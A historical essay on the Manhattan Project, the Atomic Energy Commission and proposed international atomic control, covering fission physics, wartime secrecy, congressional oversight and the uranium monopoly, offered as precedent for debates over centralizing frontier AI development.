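# Nuclear-era precedents for placing a strategic technology under a single authority

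## Fission and the idea of a single authority

A single authority is one body with the exclusive right to develop, own or operate a technology within a state or across the world. The United States placed atomic energy under such a body twice in the 1940s. From 1942 the army ran the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs. In 1946 Congress transferred control to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian board of five members. That year American officials also proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own or manage dangerous nuclear activities worldwide. The United Nations debated a version of the plan but did not reach agreement.

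People who argue about the control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now cite all three cases as precedents. The physics of uranium shaped each case because it determined which materials and factories a bomb required.

### Fission and the chain reaction

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the chemical element, and isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Uranium has 92 protons. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and about one part in 140 is uranium-235, which has 143.

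In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Frisch named the process fission, after the biological term for cell division (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*, a U.S. Department of Energy history).

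The energy of fission comes from a loss of mass. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its protons and neutrons would weigh apart. The difference is its binding energy,

B = (Z·M_p + N·M_n) − M,

where Z and N are the numbers of protons and neutrons, M_p and M_n their masses, and M the mass of the whole nucleus. Binding energy per particle is highest for elements of middling weight, around nickel, and lower for uranium. When a uranium nucleus splits into two middling ones, the fragments hold together more tightly, the total mass falls, and the missing mass appears as energy. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote the American government's official account of the bomb project. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, put the release at about 200 million electron volts for each nucleus. If every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, Smyth calculated, the energy would equal that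 of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

Fission also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Each neutron in a lump of uranium does one of four things: it escapes through the surface, is absorbed by an impurity, is absorbed by uranium without splitting it, or causes another fission. A chain reaction continues only if fission supplies new neutrons at least as fast as escape and absorption remove them. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, so N neutrons become N·kⁿ after n generations. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1. If k is 2, a single neutron could lead to the fission of every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 in about eighty generations.

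Early materials fell short of this threshold. According to Smyth, a test assembly of graphite and commercial uranium oxide gave a k of about 0.87. A purer grade of oxide that arrived in the spring of 1942 gave 0.98, and an experiment at the University of Chicago that summer gave the first value above one, 1.007.

Size matters as well as purity. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of uranium, but fission takes place throughout its volume. Volume grows faster than surface area, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical size, fission produces neutrons as fast as they are lost. In 1940 physicists guessed that a bomb of uranium-235 would need between one and a hundred kilograms. In 1941 a British government committee, code-named MAUD, narrowed the figure to about ten, small enough for an existing aircraft to carry. Its report persuaded American officials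 that a bomb might be ready in time for the war.

### The two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction but cannot serve as a bomb. An explosion depends on fast neutrons, because a reaction that relies on slow ones would blow the metal apart before much of it had split. Uranium-238 hinders an explosion by absorbing neutrons and slowing them down. According to a Los Alamos account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the isotopes differ because uranium-235 has an odd number of neutrons. A bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium-235 or plutonium pure enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. American law in 1946 called this "fissionable material" and called the uranium and thorium it comes from, including their ores, "source material".

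One route to fissile material is to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to use the difference in their masses, which is little more than 1 percent. In gaseous diffusion, they pump a uranium gas through a porous barrier that the lighter molecules cross slightly more readily, and repeat the step many times. In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply into a separate collector. Gosling notes that a single electromagnetic instrument, with the equipment of 1940, would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235.

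The other route is to make plutonium, an element with 94 protons, in a nuclear reactor. The reactors of the 1940s, or "piles", held lumps of natural uranium in a lattice of graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons to speeds at which they split uranium-235 efficiently, which kept the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbed some of the remaining neutrons and became uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the spent uranium. The chemist Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium in February 1941, and a team under Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining pile at Chicago on December 2, 1942, at a power of half a watt. The Manhattan Project built full-scale plants for both routes, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State.

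A reactor that supplies heat or electricity from natural uranium also makes plutonium, so a government could not ban bombs and leave the rest of the industry alone. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, working with consultants under David Lilienthal, completed the first detailed American plan for control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent." To control the weapon, an authority also had to control reactors, separation plants and mines.

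### Materials, plants and knowledge

Uranium is fairly common, at about four parts per million of the earth's crust, but rich ore seemed scarce. Smyth listed the main deposits as those in Colorado, around Great Bear Lake in northern Canada, at Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia and in the Belgian Congo. A bomb program also used little enough ore for one buyer to corner the supply. Gosling puts the projected American need through the middle of 1944 at 150 tons of ore, at a time when 1,200 tons of high-grade ore were already stored on Staten Island in New York.

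No other natural substance could replace uranium. Thorium can yield explosive material, but only after a chain reaction in uranium has supplied the neutrons. If clay or iron had worked as well, the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants reasoned, protection would have been "vastly more difficult." They were confident that a world authority could watch the ore, but they based this on what was known about geology in 1946, and they expected prospectors to find many more sources.

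The plants were a second obstacle for any newcomer. Before 1941 American firms had made no more than a few grams of uranium metal, of doubtful purity. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost 50 to 100 million dollars. Britain, which had led the theoretical work, could not spare the resources in wartime and sent its scientists to join the American project. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants called the finished separation plants at Oak Ridge "huge and bulky in the extreme," and the plants drew enormous amounts of power. Plants on that scale were hard to build and to hide. The consultants added that the plants' bulk was "not a law of nature," and centrifuges later allowed far smaller plants.

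Knowledge was much harder to control, because most of the basic physics was already in print. Nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared by December 1939. According to Smyth, physicists in America and abroad knew by June 1940 that slow neutrons split uranium-235, that each fission released more neutrons, and how much energy it produced. Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's new National Defense Research Committee, did not block further American publication on uranium until after that month. Secrecy could still protect measurements, industrial processes and weapon designs, but not the basic principles.

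People disagreed about how much protection this left. Some Americans argued in 1945 that no other country could repeat the work because it required so much know-how and such demanding industry. Skeptics replied that the science was worldwide, that a bomb required the same industry every country wanted for ordinary purposes, and that the military incentive to catch up was overwhelming. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada sided with the skeptics in a joint declaration of November 1945, which described atomic bombs as weapons in which "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly." The dispute was over how long an industrial lead lasts once the science is public, and it was settled in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

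### Three forms of single authority

The Manhattan Project was a secret project inside a state. Such a project depends on executive orders and military security, and it excludes outsiders largely by keeping them ignorant of its work. It can control materials, plants and knowledge all at once, but only while the secret lasts and the state keeps funding it.

A civilian agency with a legal monopoly operates openly under a statute that grants its exclusive rights, even if much of its work is secret. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC the sole owner of plants for producing fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also gave the AEC title to all fissile material in the country, with compensation for previous owners. Private companies could still own uranium mines, but they needed a license to transfer the ore once it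 had been mined. The Act gave the AEC what Gosling calls the "government monopoly" that its wartime predecessor had held.

An international owner applies the same principle to the whole world, excluding national governments as well as private firms. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would have owned or leased all useful uranium and thorium deposits, done all the mining, and run the refineries, the large reactors and the separation plants. Nations and private bodies would have kept the work that could not lead to a bomb, some of it under license. This was the most ambitious version of what people in the 1940s called international control, which meant putting atomic energy under binding international rules or an international body.

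### How to compare the cases

The same four questions apply to each authority: what it kept secret and from whom, who could check or stop it, what power its monopoly gave it, and how that monopoly ended.

Secrecy aimed at an enemy can also shut out a country's own legislature. Smyth wrote in 1945 that there had been "no chance for the Congress or the people to debate" the political questions the bomb raised. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) acknowledged in its first report to Congress that it had a legal duty to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of senators and representatives, "fully and currently informed." That duty did not by itself give the committee the power to stop the commission's work.

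The United States held two nuclear monopolies, which gave different kinds of power and ended at different times. As the only country with the bomb, it may have had leverage over foreign governments until the Soviet test in 1949. The AEC's monopoly within the United States, which gave it power over companies, universities and scientists, lasted five years longer, until the U.S. Congress (1954) passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private firms own reactors under license.

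The three cases also provide less evidence than three independent cases would, because they concern one technology in one country within a few years, and many of the same people took part in more than one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat the early attempts at international control as a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the result. They draw their lessons more from how officials formed beliefs and responded to new information than from the final failure. The same caution applies to the domestic cases.

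### Why the cases have returned

Current interest in the nuclear precedents comes from AI. Frontier AI developers, the organizations that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their day, are now mostly private companies. Some of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, traces how common the nuclear comparison has become: in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the U.S. energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She argues that the comparison is misdirecting policy, though she finds it useful as a warning about giving single individuals enormous responsibility. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the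 AI Companies*, wants the state to take over the developers. The research group Forethought, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, examines centralization, the reduction of several independent frontier AI projects to one, and tentatively concludes that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Others propose developing AGI through an international project, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out one design. The nuclear precedents are relevant to all of these positions, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private firms lead in AI.

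### Main dates, 1939–1957

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1939 | Hahn and Strassmann publish their results; Niels Bohr brings news of fission to the United States |
| October 1939 | President Franklin Roosevelt sets up a committee on uranium |
| June 1940 | Roosevelt creates the National Defense Research Committee, which takes over uranium research |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Bush to find out whether a bomb is possible and at what cost |
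| August 1942 | The army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District |
| December 2, 1942 | Fermi's team achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb and drops two on Japan |
| January 1946 | The United Nations creates its own Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), distinct from the American AEC |
| March 1946 | Acheson's committee completes the Acheson–Lilienthal report |
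| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents a modified version, the Baruch Plan, to the UNAEC |
| August 1, 1946 | President Harry Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act |
| January 1947 | The AEC takes over from the army |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| August 30, 1954 | A new Atomic Energy Act becomes law |
| July 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and inspects civil nuclear work, comes into being |

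## The Manhattan Project as a secret organization, 1942–1946

### The chain of command

A handful of men around President Roosevelt set policy for the Manhattan Project. The arrangement dates from October 9, 1941, when Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace what British scientists had concluded about a bomb. According to Gosling, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as he could on research but to seek a further presidential order before starting production. Roosevelt reserved broad policy decisions for what became the Top Policy Group: Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush, and Harvard president James Conant. The group did not include the Secretary of State or any member of Congress.

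The commitment then grew in steps, and Gosling finds no single decision that created the project. In March 1942 Roosevelt authorized Bush to bring in the army on condition of "absolute secrecy." The historian Alex Wellerstein, who reproduces Roosevelt's note, explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat it as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project. In June the policy group recommended a large expansion, with the Army Corps of Engineers building the plants, and Roosevelt agreed.

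In September Stimson put General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, in charge. The members of the policy group were too busy to supervise him, so they set up a Military Policy Committee to do it. Stimson had proposed seven or nine members, but Groves wanted three, according to the encyclopedia article *Military Policy Committee*, because he could keep three people well informed, and he got his way. Bush chaired the committee, with Conant as his alternate, and General Wilhelm Styer and Admiral William Purnell represented the army and navy. Groves sat with them as their executive officer.

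Bush's (1942) *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* described the committee as in general charge of developing and manufacturing the bombs and also of "the plans for their use as a weapon." The committee had little to do with the ordinary army hierarchy. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled that when Styer left for the Philippines late in the war, General Brehon Somervell, the army's head of supply, asked him to give Styer's seat to Somervell's own chief of staff. Groves replied that he had no power to do so and would have to ask the remaining members, Bush and Purnell.

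Groves also controlled the reports sent to Roosevelt. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, explained that Marshall and Stimson delivered them by hand and that they then came back to him, so only his office held them.

Most of the people who did the work were not on the army's payroll. Columbia, Chicago, the University of California and other universities did research under contract. DuPont operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, Tennessee Eastman the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and Union Carbide the gaseous diffusion plant there. These firms wanted protection from lawsuits, and in December 1942 the Military Policy Committee asked Roosevelt to let the government pay all costs and bear all liability. The reason, according to Bush's report, was that the hazards of the plutonium process included a very slight chance of "the complete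 destruction of life within a large area of unknown size." A small group of officials accepted this risk on behalf of residents who had no way to learn of it.

### Cost and workforce

The same report put the cost of the whole program at about $400 million, with a warning that nobody could yet estimate it even approximately. The final cost was more than five times as high. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives about $2 billion in the dollars of the time, a little under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war. The monthly accounts in the AEC's official history, which Stan Norris copied out in a comment on that article, total $2.19 billion from August 1942 through December 1946. The most expensive month was August 1944, at $111 million. By those accounts, the project had spent about $1.7 billion when it tested the first bomb in July 1945, so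 the $2.2 billion that Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* gives by that date is too high.

The Manhattan Project cost less than the B-29 bomber, which cost about $3 billion, as Wellerstein notes in an encyclopedia essay. But the project drew heavily on scarce resources, and by one estimate it was using more than half of the army's construction labor and steel in 1943.

Contractors employed 125,310 people on the project at its peak in June 1944, a figure that Wellerstein takes from a once-secret personnel report. Gosling rounds the peak to 130,000. Far more people passed through because workers often quit or lost their jobs. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at an average of 20 percent a month. The personnel report shows roughly 610,000 hirings by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the end of the war, assuming a steady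 rate of replacement. Both totals count hirings, so a person who left and returned may appear twice.

Only a small part of this workforce designed weapons. In April 1945 Groves counted about 79,000 construction workers and operators at Oak Ridge, 6,500 operators at Hanford, where construction was nearly finished, and 6,100 people at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. After Japan surrendered, the workforce shrank quickly. The army stayed in charge through 1946 while Congress argued over a successor. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, describes how badly the organization had decayed by the time civilians took it over.

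### Compartmentalization and censorship

The Manhattan Project could keep its secret among half a million people only if most of them did not know it. Civilian scientists introduced compartmentalization, the rule that each worker learns only what his own task requires, though it is usually attributed to Groves. Bush's National Defense Research Committee adopted the rule in 1940. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter in a history of American secrecy rules, Bush and his colleagues did this to convince the army and navy that professors could keep secrets.

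The army carried the rule much further, as the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes. Managers organized employees into small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss other teams' work. Engineers divided the plants' blueprints so that no single reader could tell what a plant was for. Purchasing officers required suppliers to make an item in one place and assemble it in another, and split orders for raw materials among several firms.

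Scientists worked under similar limits. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, to settle what information the two laboratories could share. They agreed to exchange only information that would help the work at both places. The agreement named the individuals who could take part and ruled out any exchange about production reactors, weapons or schedules. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. The rules inside Los Alamos were looser. That month Oppenheimer wrote a policy that Wellerstein places midway between the free exchange most scientists wanted and the strict separation Groves wanted.

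Groves had his own intelligence force to protect the project's secrecy. When the War Department decided to hand domestic counterintelligence to its regional commands at the start of 1944, he moved the agents who had been working on the project into his own organization. They eventually had eleven branch offices, and some worked under cover as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers. Because Groves commanded both the project and its security, he could accept a security risk when the project needed it. In June 1943 an army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. The next month Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay", and he later conceded that no agency responsible for security alone would have granted the clearance.

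The project's agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks, mostly careless talk, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). In 1943 they investigated several Protestant ministers in the South whose sermons discussed the devastating energy of uranium-235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who talked usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. Newspapers followed a voluntary censorship code, and Groves had words such as "plutonium," "fission" and "atomic" added to the list of words they should not print.

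These measures kept the secret from the American public and its representatives much better than from outside scientists and Soviet agents. The chemist Harold Urey told a Senate committee in 1945 that the project had been "quite obvious" to scientific friends who did not work on it, and Oppenheimer said much the same about Los Alamos. A government yearbook on minerals reported that laboratories had used most of the uranium supply of 1943 to study uranium isotopes as a source of energy. Early in 1945, visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the enrichment plant in Tennessee and told alarmed officials that any technical person could have deduced its existence. Soviet agents had sources inside the laboratories.

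### Congress and the money

The War Department hid the project's budget in two larger ones. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson explained that the money came from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and from "Expediting Production," a fund he supervised. When the department needed more, he and Marshall told a House subcommittee, off the record in closed session, that the large sums were for a secret project.

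By early 1944 the project needed so much money that Roosevelt approved telling seven members of Congress about it. In February Stimson, Marshall and Bush briefed Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June they briefed Senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. The seven learned the project's general purpose and helped get the funding approved without telling their colleagues what it was for.

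Senator Harry Truman led the committee that investigated waste in defense spending. In June 1943 his staff began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him on June 17 and asked him to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, as the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* recounts. At one point the committee resolved to visit Pasco anyway, but the War Department refused. The department's historians write that Truman did not know the Manhattan Project existed until he became president. But in July 1943 he wrote to a friend, the judge Lewis Schwellenbach, that the land was for a plant connected with a secret weapon and a terrific explosion.

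Representative Albert Engel of Michigan was harder to put off. He sat on the subcommittee that funded the army, and Patterson had talked him out of visiting a plant in 1944. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard a barrel of the material "would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year," and he threatened to oppose the project's funding and air his concerns in public. Patterson and Groves met him and two other Republicans the next day. Patterson told them that he himself "did not know the nature of it" and that Bush and the country's most capable firms backed the project. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the War Department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and perhaps letting a few trustworthy legislators tour the plants. Engel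 did not carry out his threat, and in May the army took him and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee around Oak Ridge.

Project leaders had particular reason to worry about congressmen like Engel because, as Wellerstein points out, Congress could have stopped the American bomb by cutting its funding or forcing a debate, whereas Germany probably could not have stopped it by learning of it.

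### Secrecy and speed

The army had its first usable bombs less than three years after Groves took command. Officials who had run the project credited both its concentration of power and its secrecy. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's chief deputy, told the Secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that nobody could set up another Manhattan Project in peacetime because the necessary secrecy was impossible. He called that secrecy "essential to avoid interference" with the command. Groves gave a different reason for compartmentalization. He testified in 1954 that if he had told his leading scientists about the whole project, they would have been "frittering from one thing to another."

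The case for concentrating authority is strong. A single command with first claim on money and materials could pursue several methods at once, and this did not require keeping scientists ignorant of one another's work. In December 1942 the project's leaders decided to build three major plants because they believed at least one method would fail. A panel of industrial engineers had just advised them that the electromagnetic process, at its existing capacity, was not a practical solution to the military problem, and had recommended only a small pilot plant. The leaders built it on a large scale anyway. In April 1945 it was still the only process that had brought uranium to the required purity, and the army was beginning to feed it partly enriched material from the others. A poorer or more divided program might have dropped it.

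Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had led the early campaign to keep fission research out of print, became the sharpest critic of compartmentalization. He told the Senate in December 1945 that the United States should have realized in the fall of 1940 that it could make enough uranium-235 for bombs. American scientists missed this, he said, because the relevant facts were in different compartments. British scientists, who were not separated in this way, worked it out and told Washington in 1941. Without the delay, Szilard thought, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

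The first half of this claim has some support. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, failed to circulate an early draft of the British findings, and *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* concludes that his secretiveness and that of the physicist Gregory Breit probably delayed the work significantly. The second half is much more doubtful. Szilard's timetable assumes that Roosevelt and the army would have started building enormous plants in the fall of 1940, when the country was at peace and Pearl Harbor was more than a year away. The failure he described also happened under civilian committees, before the army had any part in the work.

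A better-documented case concerns thermal diffusion, a way of partly enriching uranium by holding a liquid uranium compound between a hot surface and a cold one. The navy had been developing the method since before 1942, and Groves knew about its pilot plant by the end of that year. Ross Gunn, one of the navy's scientists, asked the project for information and apparently received none. The project showed no interest in the method until June 1944. According to Szilard, its interest began only because at least two scientists had broken the rules and told Oppenheimer's laboratory, which then officially requested information it already had. An army representative later told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week; if so, an earlier start might have shortened it further.

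Others complained of lesser harm. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back." Compton suggested in December 1942 that more people should be exempt from the rules, and Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos was too strict. Szilard said that he and his colleagues obeyed at first and later broke the rules on purpose, "because we would rather violate rules than slow down our work." If he was right, breaking the rules helped the project move faster. Concentrating money and authority made the bomb possible by 1945, and keeping the project secret from Congress probably protected it. Compartmentalization among the scientists seems to have slowed the work, though nobody has shown that the delay was large.

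### How officials decided to use the bomb

Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, and on April 25 Stimson and Groves gave President Truman his first full account of the project. Preparations for an attack were already well advanced. Groves had written on April 23 that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan," and that the first members of a specially trained air group were about to leave for their base overseas.

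A week later Stimson asked Truman for a committee to advise on the bomb and on postwar policy. He called it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to create a permanent body. Stimson was chairman, and his assistant George Harrison, an insurance executive, was his deputy. The other six members were Bush, Conant, Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and James Byrnes, whom Truman soon made Secretary of State. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur advised the committee as a Scientific Panel. Gosling records that the committee met on May 31 with Marshall present and on June 1 with executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide. Nearly everyone at these meetings had helped to build the bomb. The committee advised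 using it against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. Stimson took this advice to Truman on June 6.

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work and had more time to think about the consequences. A committee of seven under the physicist James Franck, including Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, completed a report on June 11. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, whether by secrecy or by buying up uranium, and that safety would therefore depend on an international agreement. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed and set off an arms race. The report proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

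Franck took the report to Washington, could not see Stimson, and left it with the Secretary's office. Arthur Compton attached a note objecting that the report did not consider the lives that using the bomb might save. On June 16 the Scientific Panel, which included Compton, advised that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war and that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The Interim Committee confirmed its position five days later. Only Bard changed his mind, and on June 27 he urged that Japan receive some warning.

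Szilard had meanwhile tried to reach the president directly. In May he went to the White House, where an aide sent him to South Carolina to see Byrnes, who was unmoved. In July he wrote a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. The final version, dated July 17, had seventy signatures, including Szilard's, all from Chicago. Workers at Oak Ridge signed petitions of their own, but Oppenheimer did not let Szilard's circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked Edward Teller to sign there, but Teller declined. In a letter Wellerstein reproduces, Teller wrote that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing" if it convinced people that the next war would be fatal, and that the only cause he felt entitled to take up was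 lifting the secrecy.

Some of the signers' colleagues disagreed with them. Compton had 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory polled on July 12. The largest group, 46 percent, favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States before Japanese observers, and 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily.

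Truman never saw the petition because it went through the chain of command. Szilard gave it to Compton on July 19 in an envelope for the president. Compton passed it to Nichols on July 24, and Nichols sent it to Groves the next day. Groves kept it until August 1, then had it delivered to Stimson's office while Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany. The Interim Committee's secretary, Gordon Arneson, later wrote that officials saw no point in forwarding it because they considered the question already settled.

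On July 25, the day Groves received the petition, Stimson and Marshall issued the order to attack, which Groves had written and Truman approved. It named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as targets and set the first attack for any time after about August 3, as weather permitted. It also called for dropping more bombs as they became ready, an instruction that stood until Truman intervened on August 10. The Department of Energy describes the choice to drop the bomb without warning as Truman's decision, based on the advice of Stimson and the Interim Committee. In his memoirs, Groves called it a decision not to interfere with existing plans. Truman had the power to refuse, but the officials who advised him had already chosen the target country, the weapon and the means of delivery.

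### Who could have stopped the project

Roosevelt could have ended the project at any time, and he had once reserved the decision on production for himself. Advisers outside the chain of command occasionally pressed him. In March 1945 Byrnes, who then ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned him that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a result, and that failure would bring a relentless investigation. He suggested an impartial review by outside scientists. Stimson talked Roosevelt out of any concern within two weeks. Groves could point out that eminent scientists and industrialists had already reviewed each important phase. But reviewers such as the engineers of 1942 had studied production methods and had no instructions to consider whether the country should make the material.

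Congress had the formal power to refuse the money, but members would have had to vote against a large, unexplained item in a wartime army budget and against the advice of their own leaders. Engel came closest to doing so, but he was asking about waste. The courts had no case before them. A wartime agreement required Britain's consent to the bomb's use, which Britain gave in July 1945. Individuals could leave, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb program, but his departure did not affect the work at Los Alamos.

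Germany's defeat in May 1945 tested these checks, because fear of a German bomb had been the original reason for haste. In December 1942 Bush and his committee had thought that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, though they admitted that any comparison was "nearly pure speculation." In the same report, they also gave a reason to continue without a German threat. Even if the war seemed likely to end before a bomb was ready, they wrote, the question would remain whether to pursue the work, since the United States had to be among any nations that developed atomic power. No order from Roosevelt or Truman made the project conditional on the German threat, and nobody was responsible for reopening the question when that threat disappeared. The project spent $69 million in May 1945, more than in any other month that year. The Franck committee and Szilard's petitioners did object, but to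 how the bomb would be used, and only people who were allowed to know about the project could hear their objection.

### The Smyth Report

Groves and his advisers had also planned what the public would learn. In 1944 they commissioned Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an account of the project, later published as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. On August 2, 1945, four days before the attack on Hiroshima, Stimson, Groves and Conant met British representatives to discuss whether to publish it, and the British objected strongly. Truman approved publication after the bombing of Nagasaki, and the army released the report on August 12.

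The Smyth Report gave citizens some basis for debate, as Smyth wished, and set a limit on what could be made public. Groves allowed Smyth to describe the basic physics and the general organization of the work. Smyth left out the chemistry and engineering that a rival would have needed most, and nearly everything about the construction of the bomb. His records were also incomplete because, he wrote, scientists in the early years had often left plutonium and even the bomb itself out of their papers for security.

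Employees now knew they could discuss anything in the book. It was their main guide until November, when a committee of the project's senior scientists wrote the first of the more general rules Groves had requested that autumn. In his foreword, Groves told readers not to ask for more information and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained it without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

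## How the American monopoly was guarded and how it ended

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. American officials tried to prolong this monopoly by buying up the world's uranium, keeping designs and processes secret, and, after the war, cutting off Britain, their partner in building the bomb.

### The Quebec Agreement

British scientists had helped persuade the United States to start a full-scale program, but in 1942 the Americans began giving them very little information in return. Churchill pressed for a full exchange. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he warned Bush that Germany or Russia might otherwise win the race for a weapon of "international blackmail", and he hoped that an Anglo-American monopoly would keep the peace after the war.

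Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec on August 19, 1943 (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it without each other's consent. Because the United States was paying for most of the production, Churchill gave up any claim to industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the president considered "fair and just". A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. Scientists in the two countries could exchange research freely, but the committee had to approve a separate arrangement for sharing information about large plants, which Britain would most need if it wanted to build its own.

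In September 1944, at Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill initialed a note agreeing to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both chose to end it. Roosevelt did not show the note to his advisers. After he died, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

### Buying up the ore

In June 1944 the two governments set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy uranium and thorium. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of all supplies "wherever they might be situated". A secret survey, code-named Murray Hill, collected information on deposits in more than fifty countries. The Trust bought most heavily in the Belgian Congo, where Groves hoped to exhaust the mines within ten years. It also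 sought control of uranium in Portugal and of thorium-bearing sands in Brazil and the Indian state of Travancore.

Groves paid for this outside the normal audit. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* reports that he had deposited $37.5 million in a special account by 1947. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes it as his personal bank account and says he used it to avoid congressional oversight.

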